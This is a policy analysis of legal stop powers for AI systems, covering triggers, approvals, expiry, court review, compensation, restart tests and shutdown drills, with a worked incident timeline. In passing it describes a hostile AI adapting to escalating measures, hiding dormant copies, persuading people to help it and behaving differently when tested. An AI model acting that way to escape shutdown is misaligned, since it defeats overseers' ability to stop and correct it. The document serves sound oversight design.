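The comparison is weaker for hosted AI models, because their developers can already switch them off. A law adds danger mainly when it creates a new way to access the off switch. The House bill would leave that switch with the company, so someone who broke into Homeland Security's computers could forge an order but couldn't carry it out. A direct government connection to every developer's switch would be faster but much more dangerous.

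The risk is also greater where no remote switch exists today. Anthropic can't turn off the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems. If a law required it to add that ability, the company would gain the power that Michael feared, and foreign hackers would gain a new target. Military copies may therefore need a switch that only the military can use.

### Does a legal minimum become the target?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a mandated kill switch could produce a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard that everyone just tries to meet". He argues that companies would otherwise compete on safety. Under the mandate, they could do only what the law required and point to their compliance if anything went wrong, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety".

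A shutdown power could do harm if buyers can't tell a good shutdown system from a poor one. Suppose one developer can stop its agents in ten seconds and tests this every month, while another has never tried its switch. If both can advertise that they comply with federal law, the first developer gets less reward for its extra work.

Supporters of the House bill expect the opposite. Mark Beall compares control over AI agents to car brakes and predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". If so, they would have a reason to exceed the legal minimum. Guccione thinks a mandatory switch would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of on suppliers' claims. Barlet adds that businesses invest more readily when they understand the rules. Guccione and Barlet both work for companies that sell security products, and neither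 offers evidence that these benefits have occurred.

The record so far doesn't favour Thierer's alternative. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, when no federal law set a minimum, and it gave competition as a main reason. Companies may compete on the kinds of safety customers notice, such as reliable answers. A legal minimum is most useful against catastrophes that would mostly harm people other than the customer, who gains little from paying extra to prevent them.

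Thierer's objection is stronger against the details of this bill. The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so customers couldn't verify much, and a company could formally comply even if its switch didn't work. Requiring companies to publish the results of regular tests would answer much of his criticism, because customers could then see which companies exceed the minimum.

### A break-even sum

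Whether these harms outweigh the benefit of acting sooner depends on how often each occurs. Let *q* be the yearly chance of an emergency in which advance authority would help, and *B* the loss it would avoid by letting officials act sooner. Let *m* be the yearly chance of a wrongful order, *W* the cost of one, and *K* the yearly cost of any added carelessness, or moral hazard. Advance authority is worth having if

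*qB* > *mW* + *K*

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of an emergency in which acting sooner would avoid $20 billion of losses, the expected gain is $200 million a year. Each wrongful order is assumed to cost $2 billion, and carelessness $30 million a year.

| Case | Expected gain per year | Expected cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
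| 5% chance of a wrongful order | $200 million | $130 million | +$70 million |
| 12% chance of a wrongful order | $200 million | $270 million | −$70 million |
| 12% chance, but quick appeals halve the cost of each wrongful order | $200 million | $150 million | +$50 million |
| 5% chance, but slow detection halves the loss avoided | $100 million | $130 million | −$30 million |

With the original figures, the answer changes when the chance of a wrongful order reaches 8.5 percent a year, or about one order every twelve years. Nobody can yet say whether the United States is above or below that rate. Its government took severe measures against Anthropic twice in 2026, but courts disagree about the first, and none ruled on the second.

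The calculation should include only the wrongful orders that a new law would add. If officials would have issued a third of the wrongful orders under older laws, the new law adds an 8 percent chance of one, not 12 percent. The expected cost falls to $190 million, and the power is barely worth having.

The harm from a wrongful order is hard to estimate too. Anthropic told the Californian court that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Rivals would have picked up some of that business, so society would have lost less than Anthropic did. But revenue figures don't include the warnings that engineers might withhold after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

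## How should a stop power be written, rehearsed and ended?

The break-even point depends on how the power is worded. A wrongful order does less harm if it lapses after three days, and a clear trigger makes the power harder for an official with a grudge to misuse. Several governments could still make these choices. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). In September 2026 Governor Newsom of California, who had vetoed a mandatory shutdown capability in 2024, ordered a panel of experts to study one (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026).

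### What sets it off

A fixed rule is fast and treats every company alike, but it covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. An official using judgement can respond to unforeseen dangers, but may lose time deciding whether there is an emergency. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe three exercises in which this happened in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France played cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Real incidents pose the same problem because a major cyberattack can look routine in its early stages, as Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) note in *Managing Response to Significant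 Cyber Incidents*.

A drafter can combine rules with judgment by writing a rule for when someone must make a decision and leaving the decision to that person. When a listed event happens, the holder of the power might have four hours to act or to write down why not. Mild steps that are easy to reverse, such as slowing an agent, could take effect without anyone's approval.

The listed event can be an early warning sign or actual harm. Suppose a real emergency happens once in 500 weeks, or about ten years. A warning sign comes before nine in ten emergencies, but it also appears falsely in one out of a hundred quiet weeks. Over 500 weeks there would be about five false signs and 0.9 true ones, so the chance that any given sign precedes a real emergency would be 15 percent. Suppose also that the disaster would cost $50 billion, and that stopping at the warning sign prevents 80 percent of the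 damage, while stopping after harm has begun prevents only 20 percent.

Stopping at every sign would then prevent $36 billion of damage on average, compared with $10 billion for waiting. But it would take 5.9 stops instead of one, so it is better only if each stop costs less than about $5.3 billion ($26 billion of extra damage prevented / 4.9 extra stops). Cheap measures therefore suit early signs, while the most expensive ones should usually wait for harm or much stronger evidence.

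Some frameworks already separate warnings from limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. Under that framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face restrictions on its development or release. The Institute for Security and Technology grades warnings of lost control on five levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. A law could attach a measure to each level.

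*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a trigger that doesn't need a list of dangers. Before deploying a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case" for it, and any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. If the developer claimed that a model couldn't reach the internet, one unexplained connection would count. This could catch dangers that a list would miss. However, developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, so an agency would need the power to reject vague cases. The cases are also due only before deployment, so a break-in during earlier testing, like the one at Hugging Face, might happen before the case was written.

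### Who decides

A stop order that needs approval from two officials is harder to abuse, but it also takes longer to issue if one of them can't be reached. If each official answers the phone within an hour nine times out of ten, both will answer in 81 percent of emergencies and at least one in 99 percent. If each would approve a politically motivated order one time in twenty, both would approve it only one time in 400. These figures assume that the two officials act independently, so the second signature should come from someone the minister can't dismiss.

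A law can use both arrangements at different stages. One official could order a 72-hour suspension, and a second, independent person would have to agree to any extension. This keeps the first response fast and makes it hard for one official to keep a company closed for long.

The European exercises suggest another reason for independence. The governments in the scenario had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and hurting a national asset. A minister whose job is to promote the country's AI industry probably shouldn't be the only person who can stop its leading company.

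The holder must also know whom to call. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that the developer may not be the one who controls a particular off switch. Officials would need to work out where an incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. They could prepare for part of this months earlier by keeping a list of the people on duty at each developer, cloud company and data centre, and testing the numbers occasionally. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, also recommend settling each department's responsibilities in advance and setting up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

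### How much to stop, and for whom

A series of increasingly severe measures is usually better than a single shutdown because it lets officials act earlier and with less disruption, but escalating takes time. The delay matters little if the fault is accidental. But a system that is working against its operators may adapt to each measure, as Gruetzemacher warns, so a mild step could give it time to prepare for a harsher one. The law should therefore let officials start at any level, provided they record why a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

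The ladder also needs measures for a model that its developer can't recall. In the second half of the European exercises, officials faced a rival model that was as capable as FlowGPT but had few safety constraints and openly available weights. They no longer had the leverage they had held over FlowGPT's developer. Officials could still order cloud companies to stop hosting such a model, and help hospitals and power companies protect their own systems. If a model's weights are still private, guarding them is urgent. In a scenario where AI research accelerates out of control, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours.

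Hospitals and power companies may ask to be exempt from shutdowns. A blanket exemption would leave a dangerous model running where a failure could do the most harm, and an attacker might work through an exempt customer's account. The exemption would also reward developers for selling to as many hospitals as possible. A safer option is to register essential users in advance and move them to a substitute before the cut-off. Foreign users need some provision too. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that the June order cut off British users without warning.

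Preparing users for an outage also makes the power more credible. Gruetzemacher expects officials to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* advertised a free exercise for June 24, 2026, when Fable 5 happened to be offline. The exercise invited organisations to test the minimum service they could maintain if their AI systems were disrupted.

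### When an order ends, and who checks it

A stop order that lapses after 72 hours protects better against misuse than an open-ended one, because the government has to argue for keeping it instead of the company having to argue for its removal. This is true only if the minister can't issue a new order on the same facts. The law could require fresh evidence for each renewal, or the approval of a body outside the government, perhaps by a larger majority each time, as Ackerman proposes.

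Automatic expiry is riskier for AI shutdowns than for most emergency powers, because the shutdown may expire before anyone has fixed the system. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment. One compromise is for a lapsed shutdown to become a milder restriction, such as slower service without access to tools, for a few more days while the government makes its case. This should happen only once, because the restriction still costs the company money.

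Drafters must also decide whether a court reviews the order before or after it takes effect. If a judge must approve the order first, they can prevent a wrongful stop, but the system keeps running while the case is argued. Reviewing the order afterwards allows a faster stop but may be useless, as it was for Legion, whose lawsuit over the June order ended when the government lifted the controls. To avoid much of this problem, the law could let the minister act alone for 72 hours but require a court's approval for any extension. The government would then have a strong incentive to be ready for a quick hearing.

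A judge also needs evidence from sources other than the developer. In the European exercises, the governments had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. Wasil and colleagues propose placing inspectors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants, and regularly interviewing the companies' researchers. The inspectors could tell a court what they had seen before the emergency, when the company had less reason to hide it.

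### Who pays, and who explains

A company's right to full compensation for a stop should depend on whether the evidence available at the time justified the order. If it did, the company should have no such right, even if the alarm proved false. Suppose instead that the government paid for every false alarm, and that a $0.5 billion stop was only just worthwhile at a 1.25 percent chance of disaster. At that threshold, 79 of every 80 stops would be false alarms, so the government would pay $39.5 billion for each real emergency. Officials who expected such bills would wait too long to order a stop.

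That is harsh on a company that did nothing wrong. If the company handed over its evidence promptly, a legislature might still cover part of the company's losses, but covering all of them would bring back moral hazard.

A safe harbour should protect companies that report a problem or stop a model themselves, as well as the people who order a stop. Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A law could go further and release developers from their uptime guarantees when they suspend a model in good faith. But it shouldn't excuse the original fault, or a developer could release a model carelessly and escape liability by withdrawing it quickly.

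The government can publish some information immediately, such as the trigger, the measure and the end date. It can delay publishing details that would help an attacker, as long as a court and a legislative committee see them.

### What a restart requires

Restarting after an accident may be simple. If agents caused trouble by coordinating in an unexpected way, engineers could disable the channel they used and turn the agents back on. Gruetzemacher thinks a hostile system would be much harder to remove, because it might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to help it. For a hostile system, the restart condition should include a search for copies and a decision by people who haven't been working with the system.

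Drafters can also easily require too little testing. The invented company rule at the start of the report allowed a restart after two clean repeats of the test the model had failed. An unrepaired model that copies its weights in one test out of ten will pass two tests in a row 81 percent of the time. The evaluator would need 29 clean tests to bring that chance below 5 percent. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean tests.

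Even thousands of clean tests prove little if the model behaves differently when tested, a problem Somani and colleagues raise about detection. A good restart condition therefore also requires an explanation of what caused the fault and how the repair removes it. The developer could then restore the service in stages, starting with a few customers and no access to tools. The evaluator also needs a deadline, or a model could stay off because an agency is short of staff.

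### What exercises have tested

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the government's first AI exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia responding to a simulated security incident in an AI-enabled system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records two such exercises. RAND has run its National Security Council exercise on rogue AI agents four times.

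In the European exercises, officials didn't know how exposed their countries' critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Practical information for the organisations most at risk seemed more useful than broad warnings to the public. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help. Chatham House suggests drafting international agreements in advance and leaving difficult questions, such as enforcement, until governments come to approve the agreements.

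All of these were discussions around a table, and there is no public sign that anyone switched off a working model during them. No leading developer appears to have published the results of a full shutdown drill. People in a discussion can discover that two departments both think they are in charge, but they would have to test the systems to find that a cancelled password still works on a forgotten server.

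To find that kind of fault, a developer has to practise on real machines. It could withdraw one model version from a small share of its customers at a quiet hour, without warning the staff on duty. It would then measure the time until the last request failed and check whether the substitute worked. Some customers would briefly lose service. Detailed results could help attackers, but the developer could publish the time taken and keep the technical findings private. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for developers, while Wasil and colleagues want the government to hold drills and revise its plans afterwards.

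### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer's model runs software agents for thousands of businesses, and a cloud company hosts a second copy. The agents start collecting passwords from other companies' systems, and 30 hours later a monitor raises the first alarm.

Under the improvised rules, the developer has no emergency plan and the government has no stop power written for AI. Under the prepared rules, the developer's duty team can slow the agents without asking anyone, and the developer must notify the government within two hours of the alarm. A minister can order a 72-hour suspension, which only a court can extend. The times in the table are invented and are measured from the first alarm.

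| Event | Improvised rules | Prepared rules | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | Hour 0 | Hour 0 | None |
| Developer slows the agents | Hour 9 | Hour 0.5 | The duty team doesn't wait for the chief executive |
| Engineers trace the fault to the model | Hour 14 | Hour 14 | None |
| Developer notifies the government | Hour 40 | Hour 2 | A deadline replaces a debate among lawyers |
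| Minister orders a suspension | Hour 66 | Hour 18 | Officials already have a legal basis and a trigger |
| Both copies are off | Hour 72 | Hour 19 | Officials know whom to call at the cloud company |
| Court hears the case | Hour 380 | Hour 66 | The order needs a hearing to continue past hour 90 |
| Repair is ready | Hour 158 | Hour 158 | None |
| Service restarts | Hour 314 | Hour 194 | Both sides agreed on the restart tests beforehand |

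Under the prepared rules, both copies go offline 53 hours sooner, which helps the agents' victims, and the service returns 120 hours sooner. The outage lasts 175 hours instead of 242, which helps customers. The developer also gets its hearing while the model is still off. Under the improvised rules, the court hears the case almost three days after the service has returned, and may decide there is nothing left to settle.

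Detection accounts for most of the remaining delay before the suspension. Even under the prepared rules, the suspension comes 49 hours after the first stolen password, and 44 of those hours are spent noticing the activity and finding its source. The repair still takes six days after that, and testing it takes another day and a half. A better stop power can't shorten these periods, but better monitoring and engineering could.

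The deadline for notifying the government matters almost as much as the power itself. In the example, officials need four hours to decide once they know the problem and its cause. If the developer waited 24 hours, the longest the incident-regime proposal allows, the order would come at hour 28. If it waited 72 hours, as New York's RAISE Act will allow for safety incidents, the order would come at hour 76, ten hours later than under the improvised rules. Zhang and colleagues report that California requires notice within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

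The improvised column may be too pessimistic about the stop itself, since the June order took Fable 5 offline within hours. It better matches what happened next, when the public waited nineteen days for the model to return.

### Questions for an outsider to ask

An outsider can start by asking whoever holds the power when they last rehearsed it and how long the stop took. A company that has rehearsed should be able to give the date and the number of minutes. There is no public sign that the European Commission has rehearsed its power to recall a model.

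It also matters whether the text names a person or post, and a deputy who can act at night. OpenAI's framework names a post, but Google DeepMind's doesn't, so outsiders can't tell who would be accountable for a delay.

A power should have an end date that its holder can't extend alone. The June order had no end date, and American presidents can renew national emergencies alone.

Finally, an outsider can ask whether a refusal to use the power would leave a record. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is promising here because its monitoring system raises an alert whether or not staff then pause the work. An auditor could count the alerts and ask what happened after each one. Neither the FDA's recall power nor the AI Kill Switch Act passes this test. If the Secretary of Homeland Security received a warning and did nothing, Congress might never learn that there was a decision to make.
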